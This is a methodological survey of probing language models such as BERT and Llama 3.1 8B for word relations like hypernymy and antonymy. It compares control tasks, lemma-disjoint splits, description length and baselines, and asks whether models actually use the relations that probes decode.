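Ravichander and colleagues took the two words from separate sentences. Many other experiments take both from the same sentence, which creates another shortcut. For example, "Robins and other birds sing at dawn" implies that robins are birds, and attention passes information from "robins" to "birds". A probe could then pick up what the sentence implies, even if the model had learned nothing about robins beforehand.

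A probe can also score well if the related pairs come from the same sentence and the unrelated pairs from different texts, even when the sentence doesn't state the relation. The probe then only has to detect whether two vectors have a topic in common.

Cao and colleagues therefore removed every pair whose words occurred in the same sentence. They suspect that this shortcut affected an earlier result in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2021). Limisiewicz and Mareček accurately predicted how deep a word lies in WordNet's hierarchy and how far apart two words are there, using only about 20 dimensions of BERT's vector space, but they tested only words that shared a sentence.

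In Diera and Scherp's neutral sentences, unrelated words also appear together, so a probe cannot score well just by detecting that two words share a sentence. However, the choice of test sentences cannot change which words appeared together in the model's training text.

Ravichander and colleagues found signs of this in BERT's own answers. Choosing among nine categories, BERT correctly completed 67.5% of sentences like "A robin is a ___", but only 44.1% of plural versions like "Robins are ___". It got both versions right for 36.6% of the words. Its errors included classifying cars as trees. For pairs that occur on Wikipedia in the form "X is a Y", accuracy was 78.3%, considerably above average.

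They suggest that BERT may just be recalling text it has seen. Word frequency could explain part of the difference, because BERT also did better on common words, and Wikipedia probably states the category of common things more often. If BERT does recall such sentences, a probe might detect only that a pair is familiar, as may happen with antonyms.

### Skewed labels

When one label is much more common than the others, a probe can score well by choosing it often. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) describes a dataset in which the probe must decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The correct answer is "no" for 78.33% of the test items, so a probe could get that score by always answering "no".

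Relation data can be even more uneven, since most pairs of words are unrelated. In Cao and colleagues' data, 500,000 of the 509,625 pairs of word meanings are unrelated, so a probe that always answered "unrelated" would be right 98% of the time without ever finding a relation. The experiment itself uses individual occurrences of words, and the proportions are different but still uneven, with about 770,000 hypernymy pairs and 95,000 antonymy pairs.

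For this reason, Cao and colleagues report a separate F1 score for each relation. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. They also train a second probe on random vectors and subtract its score from the first probe's. The second probe can learn little except how common each label is.

Subtracting the score from random vectors lowers the score for hypernymy on Llama 3.1 8B from 0.49 to 0.25. For indirect hypernymy, such as the link from "robin" to "animal" through "bird", the score falls from 0.55 to 0.15, so random vectors alone scored about 0.40. This is probably because the test for indirect links contains only hypernymy and hyponymy, in equal numbers. These are also the two most common labels in training, so a probe that guesses between them will be right about half the time.

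### Pairs that give away other pairs

Indirect links raise another problem. A robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, so a robin is an animal, and researchers want to know whether a model's hidden states reflect this. In *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021) sampled sets of three linked concepts from WordNet and formed six ordered pairs from each set to train their probe.

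Cao and colleagues object that the training data give away the answer. They include the indirect pair (robin, animal) alongside the two direct ones, so the probe learns from its labels that indirect pairs count as hypernymy. If it later accepts other indirect pairs, that is weak evidence that the model's hidden states reflect the pattern. Reversed pairs cause a similar problem. A probe trained on "day" and "night" labelled as antonyms can classify "night" and "day" correctly without detecting that antonymy is symmetric.

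They train their own probes only on direct pairs, and each pair appears in the data in only one order. Under these conditions, the Llama probe can still recognise indirect links to some extent, but less well as distance increases. Its score after the subtraction stays above 0.10 for links of two to six steps and falls below zero by nine steps.

With all these precautions and no words shared between training and test, Cao and colleagues' scores on Llama 3.1 8B range from 0.10 for synonymy to 0.27 for holonymy (the relation between a whole and its part). The score for antonymy is 0.15, whereas Diera and Scherp's probe identified antonyms on the same model with 98% accuracy.

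The shortcuts may not explain all of that difference. Cao and colleagues used only nouns, only 137 antonym pairs when counted by meaning, and only hidden states from the last layer. An F1 score after a subtraction is also a stricter measure than accuracy. But the two results differ so much that a figure like 98% means little without a description of the data behind it.

### Repeated items in edge-probing datasets

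Ray Choudhury and Kalra looked for shortcuts in a wider family of tests called edge probing, in which a probe receives vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label, such as a word's part of speech. They examined 17 datasets, mostly about grammar, and found that many test items also appeared in the training data. A lookup rule can label any test item that always had the same label in training.

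To see whether probes exploit this, they removed the items the rule could solve and tested probes on two versions of BERT, one trained as usual and one with random weights. The table gives results for a linear probe.

| Dataset | Items the lookup rule can solve | Trained BERT on the rest | Random BERT on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (English Web Treebank) | 89.7% | 79.7% | 25.9% |
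| Names of people, places and so on (OntoNotes) | 70.5% | 88.0% | 35.8% |
| Whether two words are linked in the grammar (Penn Treebank) | 68.0% | 64.5% | 63.1% |
| Relation between two nouns (SemEval) | 3.4% | 55.1% | 22.4% |

A network with random weights has learned nothing from text, but it still tends to give the same word a recognisable vector. A probe can use that vector to identify the word and recall its label. On the first dataset, removing the repeated items cut accuracy by 59% for random BERT but by only 16% for trained BERT. Random BERT lost more accuracy than trained BERT on 11 of the 17 datasets.

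Earlier critics noticed that probes often do almost as well on a random network as on a trained one, and concluded that the probes were learning the tasks by themselves. Ray Choudhury and Kalra reply that repeated test items largely explain the similarity. Their results support this for parts of speech and names, but not for grammatical links, where the linear probe still scores almost the same on trained and random BERT after the repeated items are removed.

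Of the 17 datasets, SemEval is the closest to commonsense relations, and it has hardly any repeated items. Trained BERT scores more than twice as high as random BERT on it, which is encouraging. However, the lookup rule detects only whole items that recur, so it would miss a dataset in which "animal" keeps appearing with the same label but new first words.

### Flawed data or a probe that learns the task

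A high score can mislead because the dataset contains a shortcut or because the probe learns the relation from its own training labels. The invented example with general second words has the first problem. Even a very simple classifier will do well on it if it can recognise general words, so the researcher has to change the pairs rather than use a weaker probe.

Even when the data has no such shortcut, a probe may memorise information from its training set, as Belinkov explains, and its score then reflects the probe more than the model. For another invented example, suppose the hidden states only identify each word. The training labels are "yes" for (robin, bird) and (trout, fish), and "no" for (robin, fish) and (trout, bird). No single word predicts the label, but a probe with a nonlinear layer can memorise all four answers and repeat them when the same pairs appear in new sentences. The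 probe would have learned from the labels which animal is a bird and which is a fish. Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto tried to detect this kind of memorisation by also training their probe on random word vectors.

Testing on new words can identify a probe that has memorised a list, but not one that has learned a general method. If the hidden states record the attributes of each concept, much as Xiong proposes, a powerful probe could learn from enough labelled pairs to answer "yes" whenever the first concept has all the attributes of the second. It would then do well on new words even if the model itself never compares the two concepts. This is one reason some researchers prefer simple probes.

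Lexical memorisation involves both problems, since "animal" is a useful cue in the dataset and the probe learns from the labels to use it. A control task, which replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones, can show how much a probe is able to memorise. But it may not reveal the flaw in the dataset, because "animal" doesn't predict the arbitrary labels.

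## Which controls make probe accuracy informative?

Controls give researchers a baseline for probe accuracy. Each one tests for a particular alternative explanation, for example that the probe learned the relation from its own labels or recognised words from its training data. Most of these controls come from research on grammar, so they need some adjustment for word pairs.

### Control tasks and selectivity

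To find out how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task with the same inputs but arbitrary labels. For parts of speech, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. Nothing a language model learns about grammar helps with such labels. A probe can only recognise the word and remember its tag. The measure they proposed is a simple difference:

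selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested it on ELMo, a 2018 language model, using two real tasks. The first was to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The second was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version of the second task, an arbitrary rule determined whether each word was attached to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

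| Probe | Task | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Part of speech | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | Part of speech | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | Part of speech | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Bilinear | Grammatical links | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | Grammatical links | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

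On parts of speech, all three probes have similar accuracy but differ in the control column. The large nonlinear probe can memorise tags for most words, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units removed much of that capacity and barely lowered its accuracy on the real task. Choosing a probe is harder for grammatical links, because the nonlinear probe is 3.3 points more accurate than the bilinear probe, which may be unable to extract some of the information.

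Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, and that the probe uses them to guess the tags.

The same figures show a weakness of this control, because control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the linear probe's control accuracy, which was 71.2% on the first layer, 65.2% on the second and 75.7% on an untrained network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that learns a prompt for the language model instead of training a classifier. The method's accuracy on random tags was 74.48%, only 19.80 points below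 its accuracy on real tags, which made it look unselective although other tests had suggested the opposite.

A high selectivity score can also mislead, because a probe can achieve one without detecting the relation between the two words. A probe that only checks whether the second word is general would be selective, since that shortcut predicts the real labels but not the arbitrary ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property, but a high score doesn't rule out this kind of shortcut.

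One remedy is a control that preserves only the suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position, which keeps the advantage of early positions but removes any other link between the states and their labels. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels still scored higher, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

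For a similar control with word pairs, a researcher could shuffle the relation labels among pairs that share a second word, such as all the pairs ending in "animal". A probe that used only the second word would be as accurate on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. Each second word would need to appear in the data under several labels.

### Lemma-disjoint splits

A word-based control task measures almost nothing under a lemma-disjoint split, in which no word appears in both the training and test vocabularies (V_train ∩ V_test = ∅). Each word's control label is drawn independently at random, so knowing the labels for "dog" and "cat" doesn't help a probe predict the label for "wolf".

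Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give a formula for the best accuracy that any probe can expect on a control task:

best control accuracy = 1 − (*u* × *e*)

Here *u* is the share of test words that did not occur in training, and *e* is the error rate of always guessing the most common label. When every test word occurred in training, *u* is 0, and a probe that can memorize enough labels can get every test word right. With a lemma-disjoint split, *u* is 1, and the best possible score is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. With five equally common relations, this is 0.20 for a probe of any size.

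Selectivity is then accuracy minus 0.20, so it adds no information beyond accuracy. The two controls overlap because the control task measures how much a probe could gain by memorising words, and the split prevents that gain. The same holds for word pairs if the second word determines the arbitrary label.

Splitting the vocabulary requires a researcher to discard every pair with one word on each side. If a random quarter of the words go into the test vocabulary, about 56% of the pairs have both words in the training vocabulary, 6% have both in the test vocabulary, and 38% are unusable. For a relation with only a few possible second words, a split may leave too little test data, and a control task is then more practical.

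### Minimum description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort as the length of a message. In their setup, a sender has the hidden states and their labels, and must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the hidden states. If both use a probe that assigns probability *p* to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a confident and correct probe makes the message short.

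The receiver doesn't have a trained probe at the start. In the online version of the method, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far. They use it to encode the next block. The total length is:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states)

K is the number of possible labels, tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block *i*, and pᵢ is the probe trained on those labels. The first block takes log₂ K bits per label because no probe has been trained yet.

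As an invented example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 word pairs, each labeled with one of five relations. Sending the first 100 labels takes 232 bits. If the probe has by then learned enough to give every later label a probability of 0.8, the other 900 labels take 290 bits, for a total of 522. Suppose another model's hidden states are harder to use, so after the same first 100 labels, its probe gives the correct label a probability of only 0.3 for the next 400 and 0.8 for the last 500. The total is then 1,088 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the relations were much easier to learn from the first model's hidden states.

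Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large nonlinear probe.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Code length in kilobits, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate with arbitrary tags than with real ones, but the code needed to transmit the arbitrary tags was almost twice as long. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on these vectors. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly for eight of the designs, and code length did not rank them wrongly for any.

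They also tested the SemEval noun relations, such as the one between "shaman" and "herbs" in a sentence about a cure. A probe on ELMo's first layer was 75.2% accurate, with a code length of 8.8 kilobits. A probe on an untrained network that kept ELMo's word vectors was 69.1% accurate, with a code length of 11.8 kilobits. The word vectors alone gave 55.8% and 15.9 kilobits, so even untrained layers help a probe by mixing in information from the rest of the sentence.

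Measuring description length doesn't rule out flaws in the dataset, because an easy shortcut also gives a short description. For instance, the probe might need very few examples to learn that a general second word indicates hypernymy. Memorising words also shortens the description if the same words recur from one block to the next, so a study of relations would need to use different words in each block.

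### Random vectors and static word embeddings

Another approach is to keep the task and change the probe's input:

controlled score = score on hidden states − score on baseline vectors

The meaning of the result depends on what information the baseline vectors contain.

| Baseline input | Identifies the word | Reflects learned word meaning | Reflects the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random vector for each occurrence | No | No | No |
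| One random vector per word | Yes | No | No |
| Hidden state from a fully untrained network | Largely | No | Partly |
| Static word embedding | Yes | Yes | No |

A probe trained on one fixed random vector per word can memorise words and learn how common each label is. Static word embeddings, which give a word the same learned vector in every sentence, are a much stronger baseline. If a probe does as well on static embeddings as on the language model's representations, its accuracy is no evidence that the model's processing of the sentence contributed anything.

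Pimentel and colleagues made this comparison in eleven languages, using multilingual BERT and fastText, which provides static embeddings. For parts of speech, the estimate of available information was higher with BERT than with fastText in only five languages. For grammatical relations, it was higher with BERT in all eleven, but by at most 12%. WordNet relations hold between words or their meanings regardless of the sentence, so static embeddings could plausibly account for much of a relation probe's score too.

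Subtraction can be unfair to the language model, though. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, imagine hidden states that contain the parts of speech of ambiguous words and nothing about the others. A probe would do worse on them than on static embeddings, since most words are unambiguous, and the controlled score would be negative even though the hidden states contain something the embeddings lack. Their solution is to give the probe both:

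conditional score = score on [baseline; hidden state] − score on [baseline; zeros]

For ELMo, the subtraction method estimated that the first layer held 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the word vectors, and the second layer 0.16. Conditional probing estimated 0.22 and 0.20, so the second layer had lost about half as much as subtraction suggested. In a conditional probe for word relations, the hidden states would only need to add information the static embeddings lack, such as which meaning of "lead" the sentence uses.

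### Do hidden states contain more information than the text?

Pimentel and colleagues also raise an objection to the whole enterprise. If the purpose of probing is to measure how much information hidden states contain about a label, the natural measure is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the label T that comes from seeing the hidden states R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the hidden states R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A model computes its hidden states from the text, so they cannot contain more information about the label than the text does. If each text also produces different hidden states, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, someone could in principle recover the text from them, so the hidden states must contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does.

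For relations, this means the words "robin" and "bird" are enough to look up the label in WordNet, so a perfect probe would need only their spelling. By this measure, an untrained network that gives every text different hidden states contains as much information about IsA as Llama 3.1 8B does.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should always prefer the most accurate probe, and that there is no real difference between hidden states encoding a task and a probe learning it. They also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since people have to memorise words to know a language.

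Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, reply that the difference is real. They write the probe's average loss as:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term measures how far the probe's predictions *q* are from the true probabilities *p*. A low loss alone does not show whether the hidden states are informative or the probe has learned to fit the labels closely.

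Zhu and Rudzicz argue that selectivity, when calculated from losses, has nearly the same error as the measure that Pimentel and colleagues prefer, which compares hidden states with a baseline such as fastText. Belinkov accepts that the two are almost equivalent in theory and in practice, but the practical evidence looks weak. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same measure were about as poorly correlated.

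A more direct reply comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who deny that mutual information is what probing should measure. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the original, but it is far less useful to a reader without the key. They propose measuring usable information instead, which depends on a family V of permitted probes, such as all linear classifiers:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

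H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can achieve. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as a model processes a text, because processing may put the relation into a form that a linear classifier can detect. The choice of family therefore amounts to a hypothesis about how the model arranges the information.

This reply seems right, and Pimentel and colleagues nearly make it too. They acknowledge that BERT may make information easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly. But the reply also means that a claim that a relation is decodable has to specify the type of probe, because a linear probe may be unable to recover a relation that a bilinear probe can recover from two word vectors.

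Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, point out that none of these controls is formally guaranteed to remove the probe's own contribution. They compare the real labels with labels from an alternative set of rules for the world that the training text describes. If the alternative labels are at least as easy to probe and the probe still does better on the real ones, what the model learned must have contributed to its accuracy. They applied this method to a small model trained on programs that steer a robot around a grid, where the rules are known exactly. For commonsense relations, researchers would need a coherent alternative world in which, say, robins are fish. They would also need to know how well probes work on a model trained on text from that world.

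### Words from different sentences

Cao and colleagues combined a lemma-disjoint split, a random-vector baseline and a comparison with fastText in their study of word pairs from different sentences. They took 68,228 noun occurrences from SemCor, a collection of articles in which annotators marked each word's WordNet meaning.

| Relation | fastText, controlled F1 | Llama 3.1 8B, controlled F1 | Llama 3.1 8B, controlled directionality |
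|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Hyponymy | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Holonymy | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Meronymy | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Synonymy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Antonymy | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Probes decode all six relations better from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model than from random vectors, but only four better than from fastText, a fixed list of word vectors. Llama's advantage over fastText is 0.09 to 0.13 for those four relations, which all have a direction. It does no better than fastText for synonymy and antonymy.

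The directionality test swaps the two words in each pair. A pair passes only if the probe predicts the correct relation in both orders. After the swap, the prediction for a hypernymy pair must change to hyponymy, while the prediction for an antonymy pair must stay the same. Before the subtraction, a quarter of Llama's hypernymy and hyponymy pairs passed.

The scores for the other relations are harder to interpret, because a pair that the probe misclassifies in its original order automatically counts as a failure. The score of 0.05 for antonymy may mostly reflect how few antonyms the probe identifies. The probe was also unlikely to learn symmetry, because it was trained on each pair in only one order and a bilinear probe doesn't have to treat both orders alike.

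In the transitivity test on indirect links, Llama's controlled score averaged 0.15 for hypernymy and 0.12 for hyponymy over all distances. The scores for fastText were −0.06 and −0.16, both worse than random vectors. Llama's hidden states therefore seem to contain information about indirect links that static embeddings lack.

Cao and colleagues then tested how much of each score came from the word itself and how much from its context. To remove the word from Llama's input, they probed the hidden state of the token before it. To remove the context, they overrode the model's attention so that each token attended only to itself, or equally to every token. They retrained the probe each time.

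For hypernymy, removing the word lowered Llama's score by 0.17 on average, while removing the correct context lowered it by 0.06. Removing the context had the larger effect on ModernBERT, which predicts masked words (0.15, compared with 0.11 for the word), and on LLaDA, a diffusion model (0.17, compared with 0.12). One passage in the paper swaps these findings, but its tables and abstract both support the pattern described here. The method may explain part of the difference, because ModernBERT and LLaDA can infer a hidden word from the text on both sides, while Llama has only the text before it.

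### Why antonymy scores 0.98 in one study and 0.15 in another

Diera and Scherp report 0.98 and Cao and colleagues report 0.15, but both used Llama 3.1 8B with a lemma-disjoint split, so memorised words cannot explain the gap. The two studies differ in almost everything else.

| | Diera and Scherp | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of antonym sentences classified correctly | F1 minus the F1 of a random-vector probe |
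| Position of the two words | In one prompt | In different sentences |
| Probe input | Average over the prompt, best layer | One vector per word, last layer |
| Classes | Five, equally common | Seven, very uneven |
| Antonym pairs | 1,000, not limited to nouns | 137, nouns only |
| Meaning of each word | Left open by the prompt | Marked by annotators |

None of the gap comes from the subtraction. Llama's F1 for antonymy was already 0.15 before it, and the probe trained on random vectors found practically no antonyms, so there was almost nothing to subtract.

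Class balance explains some of the difference. Unlike accuracy on antonyms, F1 falls when a probe mistakes other pairs for antonyms, and it falls further when antonyms are rare. Antonyms make up 20% of the pairs in Diera and Scherp's data and about 3.5% of the pairs of word occurrences in the other study. Suppose a probe finds 98% of the antonyms and wrongly accepts 2% of all other pairs. Its F1 would be 0.95 with the first mix and 0.77 with the second. For F1 to fall to 0.15 with the second mix, the probe would have to accept about 40% of all other pairs. Diera and Scherp's probes did much better than that. At the best layer for each class, they misclassified an average of less than 19% of the items in the other four classes, counting errors of every kind.

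The number of antonym pairs may matter more. Cao and colleagues divided their vocabulary into four parts and tested on one part at a time. If the antonyms were spread evenly, each round had about 77 pairs for training and about nine for testing. Diera and Scherp trained on around 800. The 95,000 antonym examples in the SemCor data are mostly the same few pairs of words in different sentences, and a bilinear probe has millions of weights to fit. A probe could therefore fail even if the hidden states did reflect antonymy.

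The layer and the ambiguity of words probably contribute too. The last layer of a language model is used to predict the next word, so it may keep less information about the current one. Diera and Scherp's accuracy for antonymy averaged 0.91 over all layers, which suggests that choosing the best layer matters little, but accuracy could still drop at the last layer. An example of ambiguity is "man", which is the opposite of "woman" in one meaning but not when it means humankind. In SemCor, the vector for each occurrence has to reflect the right meaning, whereas in a prompt that contains both "man" and "woman", each word helps to settle the meaning of the other.

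The most important difference is probably the shared prompt. When Llama processes "hot and cold are connected", its attention can pass information from "hot" to "cold", and later layers can compute that the two are opposites. A probe then only has to decode the result. When the two words come from separate sentences, the model never processes them together, so the probe has to compute the relation itself from two independent vectors. The BERT experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, which also used separate sentences, gave similarly weak results for hypernymy on new words.

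Both findings can therefore be true of Llama. It may compute a distinctive signal when two opposites appear together, even if a bilinear probe cannot identify opposites from the model's word vectors. The shared prompt more closely resembles a question such as "Is cold the opposite of hot?", which also contains both words.

But the signal found when both words share a prompt may not be antonymy itself. It could reflect how often the words occur together, or cues in the individual words. Diera and Scherp did not compare their probe with one trained on static embeddings of the same pairs. Neither study varied only whether the words shared a prompt. That would require giving Llama the same antonyms together and in separate prompts, with the same layer, classes and number of training pairs.

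## Does a model use a relation that a probe can read?

Even with good controls, a successful probe shows only that information is available at one layer, and later layers may ignore it.

### How information can be readable but unused

The last layer gives the clearest example because so little computation follows it. Suppose a model has to answer Yes or No. Its output step gives every token a score, so the choice depends on the difference between two scores:

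score(Yes) − score(No) = (w_Yes − w_No)·h + (b_Yes − b_No)

Here *h* is the last hidden state, w_Yes and w_No are the output weights for the two words, and b_Yes and b_No are constants. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, but the researcher fits its weights separately, using labels, so they need not match the model's output weights.

Suppose *h* contains only two numbers. The first is 1 if the relation holds and −1 if it doesn't, and the second varies for unrelated reasons. If the probe uses the first number and the output step uses only the second, the probe will always be right, but the model's answers will be no better than guesses. Changing the first number would never change an answer, so the model doesn't rely on the relation.

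When a probe reads an earlier layer, many more steps of computation remain before the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions information left over from earlier processing that later computation never accesses. A model might connect "robin" with "bird" because this often helps it predict the next word, even when the current question is about something else.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that networks can contain information that does not help with their training task. They trained small networks to predict whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence had its main verb in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences from the simplest network's vectors with 82.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When the same network was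 trained on an equal amount of ordinary data, the probe's accuracy was 82.4%. Much of the tense information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. With random starting vectors, both scores fell to about 61%.

They also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less accurately when the network's vectors were shorter. These networks are simpler than modern language models, but one counterexample is enough to show that a probe can be highly accurate on information that is useless for the task.

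A language model's errors provide similar evidence. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), researchers gave a model a test with about 50 candidate answers and trained a linear probe on the trials it got wrong. The probe identified the right answer from the final layer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The right answer was available just before the output step, but the model gave a different one. But a probe trained only on errors could also exploit any regular connection between the wrong and right answers, so the figure may overstate how directly the hidden state represents the right answer.

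### Attention between concepts in BERT

In an early study, *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020) argued that BERT uses commonsense relations. They examined its answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test built from ConceptNet. The test's developers took a concept, such as "bird", and three others that share a relation to it, such as "cage", "windowsill" and "countryside" for AtLocation. Crowd workers then wrote a question about birds for which only one of the three is the correct answer. Each question also has two unrelated answers, for a total of five.

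Cui and colleagues used a version of BERT that has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head assigns weights that determine how much information each token takes from every other token. For each head, they checked whether the correct answer gave more weight to the question's main concept than to any other word in the question. If the answer was "countryside" and the main concept was "bird", for example, they counted the head as successful if "countryside" gave the most weight to "bird".

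| Share of 1,147 questions on which the head succeeds | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Best head | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| Average of all 144 heads | 12.4% | 17.4% |
| Random choice of word | 10.5% | 10.5% |

The best head did almost as well before BERT was fine-tuned (trained further) on CommonsenseQA, so most of the head's tendency to favor the main concept came from BERT's original training.

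The random baseline is too easy to beat because it treats every word in the question as an equally likely choice, including words like "the" and "would". If a question has three nouns, a head that favours nouns will pick the right one about a third of the time. A head that favours the most prominent noun could do better still, without responding to the answer. Cui and colleagues could have tested this by measuring the same heads on the two unrelated answers. If the heads still gave the most weight to "bird", they would just be detecting a prominent noun.

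The researchers checked whether the pattern could come from words that often occur together. They measured how often each question word occurred with the answer in a million Wikipedia articles, and the main concept ranked first in only 1.85% of cases. But this is weak evidence against that explanation if they used raw counts, because words like "the" occur often with almost everything.

Cui and colleagues then compared attention with BERT's choices. For each head in the top layer, they found which of the five answers gave the most weight to the main concept, and counted how many heads favoured the correct answer.

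| Top-layer heads favouring the correct answer | Questions | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 158 | 20.9% |
| 2 | 119 | 52.1% |
| 6 | 88 | 68.2% |
| 9 | 57 | 93.0% |
| 12 | 36 | 100% |

The correlation is strong, but easy questions could produce it. If an answer is obvious, BERT may both choose it and give it strong attention links, even if the links don't affect the choice. The choice could also cause the strong links, since BERT may have largely computed its answer by the top layer.

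The design of CommonsenseQA makes a simple reading of the table even less likely. Birds can be found in a cage, on a windowsill or in the countryside, so the AtLocation relation alone cannot determine which of these three answers is correct. A head that reliably favours the correct answer must be responding to something else in the question.

Another of their results suggests that BERT can do without most of the attention pattern. They fine-tuned a version that takes its answer from layer 11 instead of layer 12. In the layer used for the answer, the average head matched the model's choice on 26.7% of questions, down from 45.9% (chance is 20%), but accuracy fell only from 58.6% to 56.5%. Cui and colleagues accept that the links they measured account for only part of the knowledge that helps BERT on this test.

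The paper's best evidence for reliance comes from disabling attention heads. Accuracy fell faster when the researchers started with the heads whose links best matched the right answers than when they started with the worst. Disabling heads does intervene on the model, but the researchers ranked the heads by attribution scores, which estimate how much each attention weight affects the output, so the ranking partly selects heads that matter for any reason. Disabling a head also removes everything it carries, not just the link between two concepts. Blocking only the attention from "countryside" to "bird" would have been a more specific test.

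These results come from BERT, a 2018 model that got about 59% of the questions right, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The study shows that attention patterns resembling the relations accompany correct answers, but it doesn't show whether BERT relied on the relations.

### BERT models that follow shortcuts

A model that follows a shortcut is a useful test case because researchers know what kind of mistake to expect. In *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025) fine-tuned a larger, 24-layer BERT on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. Models trained on MNLI often learn to label a sentence as following from another if all its words occur in the other one. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux then tested the model on HANS, a set of pairs designed to expose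 such shortcuts. For example, "The pupil was asked by the teacher" does not imply "The pupil asked the teacher", although it contains every word of the second sentence.

They used two probes on layer 23. The supervised probe was trained on the correct labels. The unsupervised probe, Contrast-Consistent Search, used no labels and looked for a direction in the hidden states that gives opposite scores to a "yes" and a "no" answer to the same question. Chance is 0.50 for both probes.

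| Fine-tuning data | Supervised, MNLI | Supervised, HANS | Unsupervised, MNLI | Unsupervised, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MNLI pairs | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 8,000 MNLI pairs | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 16,000 MNLI pairs | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 8,000 MNLI and 8,000 HANS pairs | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

After fine-tuning on 16,000 MNLI pairs, the model's answers on HANS were about as good as guessing, but the supervised probe was right 72% of the time. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that the model retains relevant information even though its answers follow the shortcut.

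The unsupervised probe makes that conclusion less certain because it detected almost nothing on HANS unless the model had trained on HANS pairs. The information may be present in a form that this probe cannot detect, or the supervised probe may have learned part of the task from its labels, a possibility that Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux raise themselves. A control task would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The unsupervised method is also unstable, with scores on MNLI ranging from 0.52 to 0.88 over five runs on the model trained with 16,000 pairs.

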